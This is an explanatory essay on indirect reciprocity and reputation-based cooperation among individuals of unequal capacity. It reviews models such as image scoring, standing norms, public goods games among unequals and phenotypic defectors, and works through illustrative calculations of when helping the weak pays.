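# Indirect reciprocity between unequals: does helping those who can give little back still earn a good reputation?

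## How reputation can pay for help

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which a person who helps others later receives help from third parties who know about it. It may explain why people help strangers they will probably never meet again. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested the idea in 1971, and another biologist, Richard Alexander, later named it and argued that moral systems grow out of it. Most of the theory since then describes populations in which everyone can give the same help and loses the same amount by giving it. In a smaller group of models, individuals differ. These models bear on the old practical question of whether people can earn a good reputation by helping those who can return little, or only by treating capable people well. Nearly all the components of these models come from the models of equals.

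### The donation game

The standard set-up is the donation game, in which two randomly chosen members of a large population meet as donor and recipient. The donor can give up c units of payoff to give the recipient b units, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping raises the pair's combined payoff by 4 units but lowers the donor's by 1. The payoffs from a single encounter therefore give the donor no reason to help.

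The models are evolutionary, so the players don't need to calculate any of this. Each player follows a fixed strategy through a number of encounters, then leaves offspring that inherit the strategy, in proportion to its total payoff. For human societies, the same equations can describe imitation, where people copy successful behaviour more often. Helping survives if the strategies that include it have at least as high a payoff as those that refuse.

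In direct reciprocity, the recipient repays the donor. Two players who meet repeatedly can each base their help on what the other did last time, and this can hold off defectors, players who never help, if the chance of another round with the same partner exceeds c/b. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from somebody else. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes it as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours" and remarks that this seems even more suspect than direct reciprocity, since it is unclear why anyone should return help that another person received. In an early model by Boyd and Richerson, favours passed around closed loops of people back to the first giver, and cooperation had poor prospects unless the loops were small and long-lasting. Reputation removes the need for a loop because donors only have to know how the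 recipient has treated others.

### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a model on this idea. Every player starts with a score of 0, which rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. Receiving help doesn't change a player's score. A player with strategy k helps anyone whose score is at least k, so a player helps everybody if k is very low and nobody if it is very high. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. In one simulation with 100 players, b = 1 and c = 0.1, the strategy k = 0 had displaced all others after 166 generations. Players averaged only 2.5 encounters per generation, far too few for recipients to repay their helpers directly.

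The success was less secure once Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy. When everyone helps, discriminating and indiscriminate helpers earn the same, so indiscriminate helpers can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors exploit them and take over, until discriminating players return and the cycle repeats. Cooperation was also less common in larger groups, where a smaller share of players saw each encounter. With about ten onlookers per encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

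In a simpler version, which Nowak and Sigmund could solve on paper, a player's score is either good or bad and depends only on the player's last act as a donor. Cooperation can be stable only if q, the probability of knowing another player's score, exceeds c/b. They compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which help among kin evolves if the degree of relatedness, rather than q, exceeds c/b.

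A flaw in image scoring, however, is that it lowers the scores of donors who refuse to help defectors. Suppose that B has refused a deserving recipient and that C, who discriminates, now refuses B. Observers who look only at the act lower C's score just as they lowered B's. The next discriminating donor who meets C will refuse C and lose score in turn, while an indiscriminate helper who gives to B keeps a good score. Nowak and Sigmund themselves recognized that the players whose refusals keep defectors in check are worse off for refusing.

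### Standing

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986. Everyone begins in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. Under that rule, C's refusal to help B is justified, and C remains eligible for help.

When Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) added errors to the analysis in *A tale of two defectors*, they found that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity, whereas a standing strategy makes cooperation evolutionarily stable. Errors matter because in a population of helpers who never fail to help, nobody has a bad score, so the flaw in image scoring has no effect. A single failed attempt to help produces the first bad score, and each refusal that follows from it can produce another.

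Observers need to know more to apply standing than to apply image scoring. For image scoring, they need only see what the donor did. For standing, as Panchanathan and Boyd note, they also need information about intent, because the same refusal may be selfish or justified. An observer who is wrong about the recipient's standing will misjudge the donor, and the mistake can spread. It is unclear whether people use this extra information. Nowak and Sigmund thought Sugden's rule a good approximation to real communities, but Sigmund later reported experiments in which many participants seemed content to judge the act alone, as he observed eBay's ratings do. He also cites Berger's result that a tolerant version of scoring, which looks at two past acts and forgives a single refusal, can sustain cooperation, so the case against image scoring applies only to its strict form.

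### How to write down a norm

A social norm consists of two rules. The assessment rule determines whether observers call an act good or bad, and the action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved. The table below shows the assessment rule of simple standing, with one line for every situation that observers can meet. Simple standing is a version of Sugden's idea in which the donor's own earlier reputation makes no difference.

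| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Act | New reputation of donor, simple standing | The other seven of the leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | good |
| good | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| good | bad | help | good | good or bad |
| good | bad | refuse | good | good |
| bad | good | help | good | good |
| bad | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | help | good | good or bad |
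| bad | bad | refuse | good | good or bad |

Image scoring counts every refusal as bad, so it would have "bad" in the fourth and last lines, where a donor refuses a bad recipient. It agrees with simple standing in the other six. The action rule that goes with simple standing is to help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the rest.

Eight lines with two possible verdicts each allow 2 to the power of 8, or 256, assessment rules. A donor faces four combinations of reputations and can help or refuse in each, which gives 16 action rules and so 4,096 norms in all. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched these in 2004 and found that only eight of the assessment rules, known as the leading eight, keep a population cooperative and stable when b is only slightly larger than c, each with a suitable action rule. The last column shows that they agree on five of the eight lines. Helping a good recipient earns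 or preserves a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad one, and a good donor may refuse a bad recipient without penalty. A bad donor can therefore recover by helping someone good.

The norms in this group differ in how they judge donors whose recipients have bad reputations. Under stern judging, another well-known member of the group, a donor who helps such a recipient gets a bad reputation. Simple standing does not penalise this help. Under both norms, a donor with a bad reputation regains a good one by refusing to help another person with a bad reputation, which Sigmund finds rather odd.

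A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few individuals who behave differently earn less and so cannot spread. Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested the leading eight norms only against dissidents who act differently while everyone continues to assess in the same way. Their test did not cover dissidents who assess differently, and Sigmund reports that in a population containing only followers of simple standing and followers of stern judging, neither has an advantage. Stability also doesn't explain how a norm gets started. Refusing everyone is evolutionarily stable too, because a good reputation brings no benefit where nobody acts on it.

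### When help pays among equals

Consider a donor in good standing who meets a recipient in good standing, in a population that follows one of these norms. Refusing saves c now. Let w be the chance that there is a further round, and q the chance that the refusal becomes known to the person who then has to decide about helping the refuser. If both things happen, the refuser misses a benefit b that a helper would have received. The expected loss is the product of the three, and helping pays when

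w × q × b > c.

With b = 5, c = 1, w = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the left side is 2.25. A donor who refuses saves 1 but can expect to lose 2.25, so helping is better by 1.25. This advantage shrinks as refusals become known less often, and vanishes at q = 0.22. Sigmund also multiplies the left side by 1 − ε, where ε is the chance that someone who means to help fails to. At ε = 0.1, the expected loss drops to about 2.03, because later donors would sometimes have failed to help the refuser anyway.

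The calculation includes only one lost benefit for a refusal because reputation in these models depends on a player's latest act as a donor, so a refuser can restore his reputation by helping the next time he is a donor. Before then he may miss several benefits or none, depending on how often he is a recipient. In Nowak and Sigmund's two-score model, where roles are assigned at random in every round, the expected loss is wqb/(2 − w). With the same numbers, that is 2.05, slightly less than 2.25, and the gap closes as w approaches 1.

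Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, reach the same result by a more general method. They consider players who interact indefinitely and compute how much more a player with a good reputation earns in the long run than a player with a bad one. For norms like simple standing and stern judging, which disregard the donor's earlier reputation, the difference is exactly b. It can be larger under norms that make a bad reputation harder to shed.

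### Noise and missing information

Glynatsi and colleagues use this quantity to derive a test that a norm must pass in each of the four combinations of reputations. The test multiplies what a good reputation is worth by how much helping, compared with refusing, raises the donor's chance of having one. The product must be greater than c where the norm prescribes help and less than c where it prescribes refusal. Donors therefore have no incentive to help when observers would think just as well of them for refusing.

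The test also gives the exact price of mistakes. Simple standing and stern judging are both stable if and only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε′)],

where μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that intended help fails, and ε′ the chance that a refusal passes for help. If each kind of error occurs one time in ten, b must be at least about 1.54 times c, which the example above satisfies comfortably. Wrong verdicts do the most damage. With μ = 0.4 and no other errors, the required ratio is already 5.

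The effect of missing information depends on whether acts go unseen or reputations are unavailable. Kim and Murase (2025) compare the two cases in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. If an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, the condition for cooperation stays the same. When observers see half of all acts, for example, a refusal is half as likely to ruin a reputation, but a ruined reputation lasts twice as long on average because half the acts that would repair it also go unseen. With b = 5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5, the same as under full observation. If instead a reputation is sometimes unavailable and donors treat the unknown person as good, nothing offsets the missing information, and the requirement becomes q × b > c. The q in the condition for equals is therefore the chance that the refuser's record is available when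 a later donor decides whether to help, not the number of people who saw the refusal.

The cancellation also requires players to stay long enough to outlive a bad reputation, and observers to agree with one another. Both of the 2025 papers assume this agreement, which is a strong idealisation. Sigmund describes simulations by Uchida in which each player keeps a private list of who is good and bad. Under stern judging, even the slightest departure from perfect information eventually made the lists no more accurate than coin tosses. Simple standing did much better. A rough calculation for rarely observed acts puts the share of others whom a player regards as good at about 91% when one in a hundred attempts to help fails. So a norm that seems as strong as another when everyone shares the same opinions can be far weaker when opinions differ.

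All of these results assume that the players are interchangeable. Everyone can give b at a cost of c, everyone is as likely to be a donor as a recipient, and anyone who fails to help has either refused or made a mistake. The b in the condition is the benefit that a donor can expect to receive later, and it equals the benefit the donor gives now only because all individuals are alike. If some can give much more than others, or cannot give at all, the two benefits differ.

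## What unequal capacity means, and where it enters the helper's calculation

Words like "strong" and "weak" cover several differences between people, each of which enters a helper's calculation at a different place. People differ in the benefit they can give. A doctor can do more for an injured stranger than most passers-by can, which means a larger b in the donation game. People also differ in how much they sacrifice by giving. An hour of childcare is a smaller sacrifice for a pensioner than for a parent with two jobs, even if it does the recipient the same good, so the pensioner has a smaller c. Some people, such as hospital patients, temporarily can't help at all. This could be modelled as a benefit of zero, but it raises a separate problem because onlookers may be unable to tell someone who couldn't help from someone who didn't want to.

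Benefit, cost and the ability to help at all make up a person's capacity. People's situations also differ in how often they give help compared with how often they need it, and in how visible their acts are. A lifeboat crew goes out many times for every time one of its members needs rescuing, whereas neighbours who borrow each other's tools give and need help about equally often. More people hear about a mayor's refusal to help than about a night porter's.

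These differences are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A rich person can typically give more than others, feels the loss less, rarely needs help and attracts attention. Feeling the loss less and being more visible make helping more attractive to the donor, but rarely needing help makes it less attractive.

### When the recipient has to repay

In direct reciprocity, the recipient's own capacity decides whether help pays. Suppose two people meet repeatedly and can both help in every round. Person 1 can give b₁ at a cost of c₁, and person 2 can give b₂ at a cost of c₂. Each helps until the other refuses, and after that never again. If person 1 keeps helping, she gains b₂ − c₁ in every round. If she refuses, she receives b₂ once more and nothing afterwards. With w as the chance of a further round, helping is better if

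w × b₂ > c₁.

The benefit she gives, b₁, does not appear in this condition. With c₁ = 1, she will help a partner who can give 5 as long as w is above 0.2. If the partner can give only 1.2, w must exceed 0.83, and if he can give no more than 1, no future is long enough to make helping worthwhile for her. The weak partner may be very willing to cooperate, since he stands to lose b₁, but the help he could withhold is too small to give her a reason to help him.

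Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out this logic for groups. They start from the premise that direct reciprocity requires players who are equal enough to have some leverage over one another. In their main example, a public goods game, each player i receives an endowment eᵢ, like an income, in every round and decides what fraction of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity rᵢ and splits the pot equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, a contribution of 10 becomes 16 and each player gets 8, so the contributor loses 2 and the other player gains 8.

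Hauser and colleagues proved that full contributions from everyone are possible if and only if a strategy called Grim can sustain them. Grim contributes everything until somebody else fails to, and then never contributes again. No threat is harsher, so if Grim can't keep a player in line, nothing can. The condition, for every player i who has an endowment, is

w × (1/n) × Σ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ,

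where the sum runs over all the other players. On the left is what player i would lose in a later round if everyone else stopped contributing, weighted by the chance that the round takes place. On the right is what player i saves now by keeping the endowment.

Extreme inequality therefore prevents cooperation. As one player's share of all endowments approaches 100%, the left side shrinks towards zero for that player, while the right side doesn't. For two players who both have a productivity of 1.6, the limit is a share of 80%, even if the game is certain to continue. Above that limit, the richer player does better by keeping the money, even if the poorer player responds by withholding everything forever.

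### Five treatments and what people did

The team tested the theory on pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Of 436 recruits, 203 pairs finished the game. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from the 20th on, there was a 50% chance of another round after each one. Both players knew both endowments and both productivities, and saw after each round what the other had given. The table lists the five treatments, and its fourth column shows the result of applying the condition above to each.

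| Treatment | Endowments, player 1 and 2 | Productivities, player 1 and 2 | Lowest w for full contributions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | Both gave similar shares, mostly high |
| Endowment inequality | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | Both gave less, the richer player a smaller share |
| Productivity inequality | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | No difference in the shares given |
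| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | Highest joint earnings of all five |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None | The richer player gave far less |

Where the more productive player was also the richer one, most rich players matched the share that the poorer player gave, even though this meant giving three times as much. Where the richer player was the less productive one, cooperation broke down. For that pair, the condition would require a w of 1.1, which is impossible because w is a probability. In 12.4% of the rounds in this treatment, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer player also gave 25, a third of what they had. This fits the same condition, which requires a w of only 0.37 when each player gives 25. So the poorer player has enough leverage to make the richer one match the amount, but not the share.

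The result for endowment inequality is less obvious, since a w of 0.75 is within reach in a game that is certain to last 20 rounds. Hauser and colleagues point out that Grim is a poor guide once players make mistakes, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. In their simulations, cooperation depended on a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift, in which players contribute if everyone gave the same share in the last round and otherwise withhold. That strategy is not an equilibrium when players of equal productivity have endowments of 75 and 25, so the simulations predicted little cooperation in this treatment, and the experiment then found little. This was one experiment, with about 40 anonymous pairs in each treatment, but its ranking of the treatments fits the theory well.

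### When unequal endowments help

Unequal endowments can also make cooperation easier. If players have equal endowments but unequal productivities, the least productive player is the most tempted to keep the money, because less of each contributed unit comes back. Giving that player a smaller share of the total endowment reduces what they can gain by withholding and increases what the others can withhold in return. In one of the three-player examples, with productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, full cooperation requires a w of at least 0.43 if endowments are equal, but is possible at w = 0.3 if the more productive players have more. For the pair with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the formula for the best split gives the more productive player about 69% of the total endowment, and cooperation then needs a w of only 0.17.

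Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, extended this to groups of any size and separated two goals for distributing endowments. A resilient distribution sustains cooperation at the lowest possible w, while an efficient one maximises the group's total payoff at a given w. Both give more to the more productive members. The efficient distribution is always more unequal than the resilient one, unless productivities are equal or w is so low that only one distribution works. With productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the resilient distribution yields a total payoff of 2.025 per round and the efficient one, at w = 0.3, yields 2.174.

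The case for inequality weakens in larger groups. In the most resilient distribution, the largest endowment can be at most (n − 1)/(n − r) times the smallest, where n is the number of players and r is the highest productivity. For three players with productivities just under 3, this limit allows almost any ratio, and the most resilient distribution gives nearly everything to one player. When Hübner and colleagues doubled the group to six players with the same productivities, the limit fell to about 1.7. Like the earlier team, they found that too much inequality makes cooperation collapse.

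Some of their efficient distributions give the least productive player nothing. In a simulation of the game with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the group earned most when the endowments were 65%, 35% and zero. The player with nothing still received a third of the pot and counted as fully cooperative under the paper's definition. This doesn't show that the strong choose to support the weak, because players in a public goods game can't exclude anyone from the good. But the two contributors keep each other contributing, and the third player benefits despite having no leverage over either of them. This can't happen in a pair, because when one player has nothing, the other contributes nothing. With indirect reciprocity, the same kind of benefit is possible even when donors *can* exclude a recipient.

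### Inequality and reputation in separate chapters

*Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, a doctoral thesis (Hübner, 2025), covers unequal players and indirect reciprocity, but separately. Its two chapters on unequal players concern direct reciprocity in the public goods game. One is the work on resilience and efficiency, and the other shows that unequal players can sometimes gain more from their contributions by varying them from round to round. In the chapter that includes indirect reciprocity, all players have the same payoffs and every pair is equally likely to be drawn.

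That chapter does indicate how much third parties can add among equals. Let n be the size of the population and ε the chance that an onlooker misperceives what a player did. For the donation game, Hübner cites a result by Schmid and colleagues on how likely it must be that the same two players will meet again. Direct reciprocity requires a probability of at least c/b. Indirect reciprocity requires only

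c / (b + (n − 2) × [(1 − 2ε)b − c]).

With b = 5, c = 1, 50 players and one misperception in ten, the first figure is 0.2 and the second is below 0.007. Two people who will almost certainly never meet again can cooperate because 48 others may meet either of them. We can't tell from the formula what this implies for a recipient who has nothing to give, because it uses the same b for every player.

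### The condition when only some can help

The following illustrative model extends the condition for equals as little as possible, and its numbers don't come from any published model. Suppose a share s of the population can give a benefit b at a cost of c, and the rest can give nothing. Everybody knows who belongs to which group, and nobody blames the weak for failing to give. A norm is inclusive if a donor loses reputation by refusing a weak recipient in good standing, and exclusive if only a donor's conduct towards capable recipients counts. Under both norms, the donor's next good act restores a lost reputation.

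Now a strong donor in an inclusive population meets a weak recipient. Refusing saves c and leaves the donor with a bad reputation until the next turn as a donor. How much this costs depends on what happens in between. Let r be the number of times a person needs help in some period, and d the number of times the same person is in a position to give it. Then the refuser will need help r/d times on average before there is a chance to make good. Each time, the person he turns to is strong with probability s. If that person is weak, no help would have come anyway, whatever the refuser's reputation. A strong helper knows of the refusal with probability q, and then withholds b. If w is the chance that the refuser is still around to need help, helping pays when

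w × q × (r/d) × s × b > c.

With s = 1 and r/d = 1, this is the condition for equals.

The condition for helping includes s × b, the average capacity of the people the donor may later turn to, but not the capacity of the particular recipient. (If ability varies by degree, the average benefit those people can give replaces s × b.) Under an inclusive norm, observers lower the donor's reputation as much for refusing someone with nothing as for refusing someone with plenty, so the donor loses the same amount either way. In direct reciprocity, a recipient with nothing would contribute w × 0 to the left side, so no donor would help.

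If b = 5, c = 1, s = 0.5 and w = q = 1, and the donor needs help as often as he can give it (r/d = 1), the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1, so helping the weak leaves the donor clearly better off. He continues to benefit until the share of strong individuals falls to 0.2.

The condition also omits the donor's own ability to benefit others. If the cost of helping is the same, someone who can give 500 has no more reason to help than others who can give only 5, because a good reputation brings in only what others can give. The most useful helpers could therefore have the weakest incentives relative to what the recipient loses if they refuse.

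### How often a person needs help

A low r/d can reverse this result. Suppose the strong donor needs help only once for every five turns as a donor, so that r/d = 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged. The left side drops from 2.5 to 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so the donor does better by refusing. The donor breaks even at r/d = 0.4.

A person who hardly ever needs help has little use for a good reputation and therefore little reason to help anybody, strong or weak. This causes the failure, rather than the presence of weak people. Even if everyone were strong, the left side at r/d = 0.2 would be 1, which only equals the cost. A lower cost of helping can make up for a donor's rare need for help. If the cost is 0.01 instead of 1, the donor with r/d = 0.2 stands to lose 0.5 by refusing and saves only 0.01. Helping is then the better choice for anyone who needs help more than once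 in 250 turns as a donor.

People in need will probably look for someone who can help, rather than ask at random as in the model. Strong individuals then get 1/s times as many requests, which lowers r/d from 1 to s. But when they need help themselves, the person they ask is now certain to be strong. The two effects cancel, and the expected loss from a refusal is still w × q × s × b. A shortage of capable people therefore weakens the incentive to help in both cases. If people ask at random, helpers are hard to find, and if they seek out the strong, each helper gets more requests.

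Models of reputation usually fix r/d at one by drawing the two roles at random. Examples range from *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) to *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026).

*Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (Iwagami and Masuda, 2009) studies people with unequal numbers of partners, but for another kind of indirect reciprocity. In upstream reciprocity, a person who has received help passes it on to someone else, and nobody keeps track of reputations. The model has 10,000 players on a network in which most have a few neighbours and some, the hubs, have very many. A player can start a chain of help by giving to a random neighbour, who can pass it on or keep the benefit. Players occasionally copy their most successful neighbour.

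At the start, players who never helped earned more than generous players with the same number of neighbours. But payoffs also rose roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours, so the best-connected players, the hubs, earned the most. Neighbours imitated the hubs, so a generous hub did well because its neighbours began to help it in return, while a selfish hub ended up with selfish neighbours and earned little. Hubs became generous first, and generosity spread from them. With a cost of 1, generosity survived at a much smaller benefit than on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours. On one such network, where each player had eight randomly assigned neighbours, a benefit of 10 was not enough.

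This doesn't answer the question about r/d, though. A hub lies on more chains than other players, so it both receives and gives more often, in roughly the same proportion. Iwagami and Masuda varied how active people are. They did not vary how much people need relative to what others ask of them, which is what weakens the incentive in the illustration.

*Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (2011) comes closer by modelling entirely fixed roles. Buyers decide whether to trust a seller they don't expect to meet again, and sellers decide whether to honour that trust. Only sellers have reputations. Even image scoring can then sustain cooperation, because a buyer who turns down a dishonest seller has no score to lose. Sellers need buyers' custom, which a good reputation attracts, though they never need buyers' help in the sense of the donation game. A strong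 party that will never need rescuing may therefore still have a reason to treat weaker parties well, if they have something else it wants and can take it elsewhere.

### Who sees the act

Visibility enters through q, and its effect depends on which acts go unseen. Kim and Murase found that unseen acts don't harm cooperation among equals, because they make a bad reputation last longer but also make it less likely to arise. The same argument holds among unequals as long as help to the weak is as visible as help to the strong, but often it will not be. Capable people may have more friends to tell about a slight, or may be in places where more people are watching.

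Suppose, in the same illustration, that onlookers see every act towards a strong recipient but only one in five acts towards a weak one. With s = 0.5, they see 60% of a donor's acts on average. A donor who refuses a weak recipient loses his good reputation with probability 0.2, and the bad reputation then lasts for 1/0.6, or about 1.7, turns. He can therefore expect a third of a turn in bad standing for each refusal, compared with one turn if all acts were equally visible. The expected loss at r/d = 1 shrinks from 2.5 to about 0.83, which is less than the cost of helping. Strong donors then do better by refusing to help the weak, even though everyone would still condemn the refusal if they saw it.

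Uneven visibility is a greater threat than low average visibility. The extreme case is an exclusive norm, under which observers ignore acts towards weak recipients, so those acts don't affect the donor's reputation. The donor can't tell whether observers ignored an act or never saw it.

### What the strong earn under each norm

That helping the weak pays for each strong individual under an inclusive norm doesn't mean that the strong like the norm. Suppose that everybody has one turn as a donor and one as a recipient per round, and that w = q = 1. Under an inclusive norm, a strong individual pays c in every round and receives b whenever the donor he meets is strong, which makes

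s × b − c.

Under an exclusive norm he receives just as much but pays only when the recipient is strong, which makes

s × (b − c).

The difference, (1 − s) × c, is what he gives up to help the weak. The table gives the payoffs per round for b = 5.

| Share of strong s | Cost c | Strong, inclusive | Strong, exclusive | Gain from exclusion | Weak, inclusive | Weak, exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
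| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.49 | 2.495 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 1 | 0 |

When helping costs 1, the strong stand to gain a good deal from exclusion, and the fewer of them there are, the more they gain. When one person in five is strong, the inclusive norm removes everything they would otherwise earn from cooperating. This is also the point at which a single strong donor stops gaining by helping. The two points coincide because someone who always refuses earns nothing, so following the norm is worthwhile only while it yields more than that.

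When the cost of help, c, is 0.01, the strong would gain little without the weak (0.2% of their payoff at s = 0.5). The weak would still lose as much as before, because what they receive depends on b, not c. In all four rows, the strong as a group save c for each refusal and the weak as a group lose b.

The gain from exclusion is always small if c is small, but the payoff to the strong under the inclusive norm, s × b − c, is also small if s is small. With c = 0.01 and b = 5, that payoff is negative once fewer than one person in 500 is strong, so even with a small c, helping can be a heavy burden on the few who are able to do it.

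### Why nobody excludes alone

Under an inclusive norm, strong individuals don't start refusing the weak one by one, even if exclusion would benefit the strong, because the others would punish the first to try. With s = 0.5, b = 5 and c = 1 again, a strong individual who helps only the strong refuses in half of his turns and so has a bad reputation half of the time. He saves 0.5 per round on average but loses 1.25, half of the 2.5 he used to receive.

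| What one strong individual does | If the others judge by the inclusive norm | If the others judge by the exclusive norm |
|---|---|---|
| Helps strong and weak | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Helps only the strong | 0.75 | 2 |

Either norm is stable once everyone else follows it. A lone excluder ends up with half of what he had, and a lone benefactor in an exclusive population loses 0.5 per round by helping the weak and earns no credit for it. The strong get their best result, 2, only if they change the norm together. Evolutionary stability doesn't cover this possibility, since it concerns a few individuals who deviate while the rest follow the norm.

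A joint change doesn't need to include everyone. Suppose that a share x of the strong have begun to disregard what people do to the weak. A donor who refuses a weak recipient then loses b only if the next strong helper is not one of them, so the expected loss falls from 2.5 to (1 − x) × 2.5. Once x is above 60%, each strong individual does better by refusing the weak, and the rest can be expected to follow. At a cost of 0.01, the threshold is 99.6%. A low cost of helping therefore reduces what the strong would gain from exclusion and makes the change much harder to bring about. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the damage that disagreement among helpers can do to cooperation.

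How x could rise that far is unclear. The strong might agree on it openly, most easily if they are few and know each other. It might also happen without a plan. As long as nobody refuses the weak, people who care about such refusals and people who don't will give the same verdicts and earn the same payoffs, so indifference could spread by chance. Mistakes would slow or speed this up, depending on how the indifferent treat somebody who has failed a weak recipient by accident. Hauser and colleagues raise a related worry about formal sanctions, noting that unequal groups may disagree about which norm to enforce and that the better endowed may be able to manipulate the institutions that enforce it.

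The opinions of the weak don't affect any of these calculations, even if they condemn every refusal. A bad reputation hurts only if the person who holds the low opinion has help to withhold. Buyers in the trust game have more influence because they can refuse to buy.

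## Individuals who cannot help, for a time or for good

The calculations for inclusive norms assumed that everybody knows who is weak and that nobody blames the weak for failing to give. If observers don't know who is weak, they can't distinguish people who are unable to help from people who refuse. Biologists call those who are unable to help phenotypic defectors. Their strategy may be to help, but a condition such as illness or a lack of resources prevents it. For some the condition is temporary and they can help later, while others will never be able to help anyone.

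### Why people who never help can stabilise cooperation

In *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (1999), Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone added phenotypic defectors, individuals who cannot help, to Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model. According to *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics* (2021), these individuals required recipients to have an image score of at least k = +7, which none could reach, and their offspring did not inherit this threshold. Paradoxically, their presence stabilised the discriminating helpers.

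In the original model, cooperation broke down because unconditional helpers earned as much as discriminators and could spread by chance. If some people cannot help, some recipients always have bad scores, so the two kinds of helper no longer earn the same amount.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from the 1999 paper, that 10% of a population can never help, that b = 5 and c = 1, and that a score depends only on a player's last act. A discriminator who refuses an unable person saves 1 but gets a bad score under image scoring. Before his next turn as a donor, he will need help once on average, and he loses 5 if the person he asks is an able discriminator. If discriminators make up a share y of the able, his expected loss is 0.9 × y × 5, or 4.5y. Refusing is the better choice only while y is below 22%. Discriminators therefore recover when they become rare, but can't displace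 unconditional helpers.

At exactly 22%, helping and refusing are equally good, so players who always refuse earn as much as the others. Players who cannot help keep discriminators from dying out but do not remove the flaw in image scoring. This may be one reason why results diverge. *A tale of two defectors* found that image scoring fails once intended help sometimes goes wrong, even though such failures produce much the same kind of bad score as inability does.

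Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tested the idea in larger simulations, with 10,000 individuals in groups of 100, b = 2 and c = 1. Without phenotypic defectors, players helped in about 52% of encounters, and cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles. When Roberts prevented a random 10% of each generation from helping, the cycles stopped and cooperation settled at a moderately high level. Unconditional helpers coexisted with players who helped anyone whose last act wasn't a refusal. With Roberts's values for b and c, discriminators make up 56% of the able in the illustration, which is at least compatible with this coexistence.

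Sherratt and Roberts reported a parallel effect in direct reciprocity in *The role of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism* (2001). Reciprocators, who stop helping a partner who refuses, do no better than unconditional helpers when every partner cooperates, but they do better when some partners cannot help. If a partnership lasts ten rounds on average, an unconditional helper loses c ten times to a partner who cannot help, while a reciprocator loses it only once. A reciprocator has no reputation to lose by stopping, so this advantage is more secure than under image scoring.

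### Whether the unable receive any help

Discriminators persist because some people are unable to help, but they give those people almost no help. Under image scoring, an unable person starts with a neutral score, and most discriminators will help him until he first fails to help someone. After that, he gets help from unconditional helpers and from players who tolerate bad scores. He can still do fairly well if there are many such players. In the illustration, if 78% of the able help everyone, he gets help in about 70% of his turns as a recipient, compared with 90% for someone with a good score.

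This support depends on the flaw in image scoring, that donors damage their own reputations by refusing the unable. Under simple standing, an unable person loses his good reputation when he fails to help a recipient in good standing, and others can then refuse him without damaging theirs. He regains it only by "refusing" someone who also has a bad reputation, an oddity that Sigmund noticed. If 10% of the population can never help and nobody makes mistakes, the unable would be in good standing about 9% of the time. Four of the leading eight norms require a donor with a bad reputation to help somebody before observers think well of him again, so a person who can never help would permanently lose his good reputation the first time he failed.

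People who cannot help fare worse when donors can choose whom to help. In another version of Roberts's model, donors searched the group for a recipient whose last act had been to help. Cooperation rose to 96% without phenotypic defectors but fell to 81% with them, which Roberts regards as the inevitable result of adding people who don't cooperate. The defectors' own failure to help explains only part of the drop, because cooperation would still have been about 86% if the other 90% of the group had kept helping at the old rate. Since a person who cannot help can never have a positive score, these donors would choose him only when they found nobody better, which would rarely happen after the first few encounters.

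Individuals who cannot help could still benefit if donors had some other reason to help them. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (2003), in *From reciprocity to unconditional altruism through signalling benefits*, suggest that donors may have one because generosity can become a sign of their own quality.

### Inability as a risk that everyone shares

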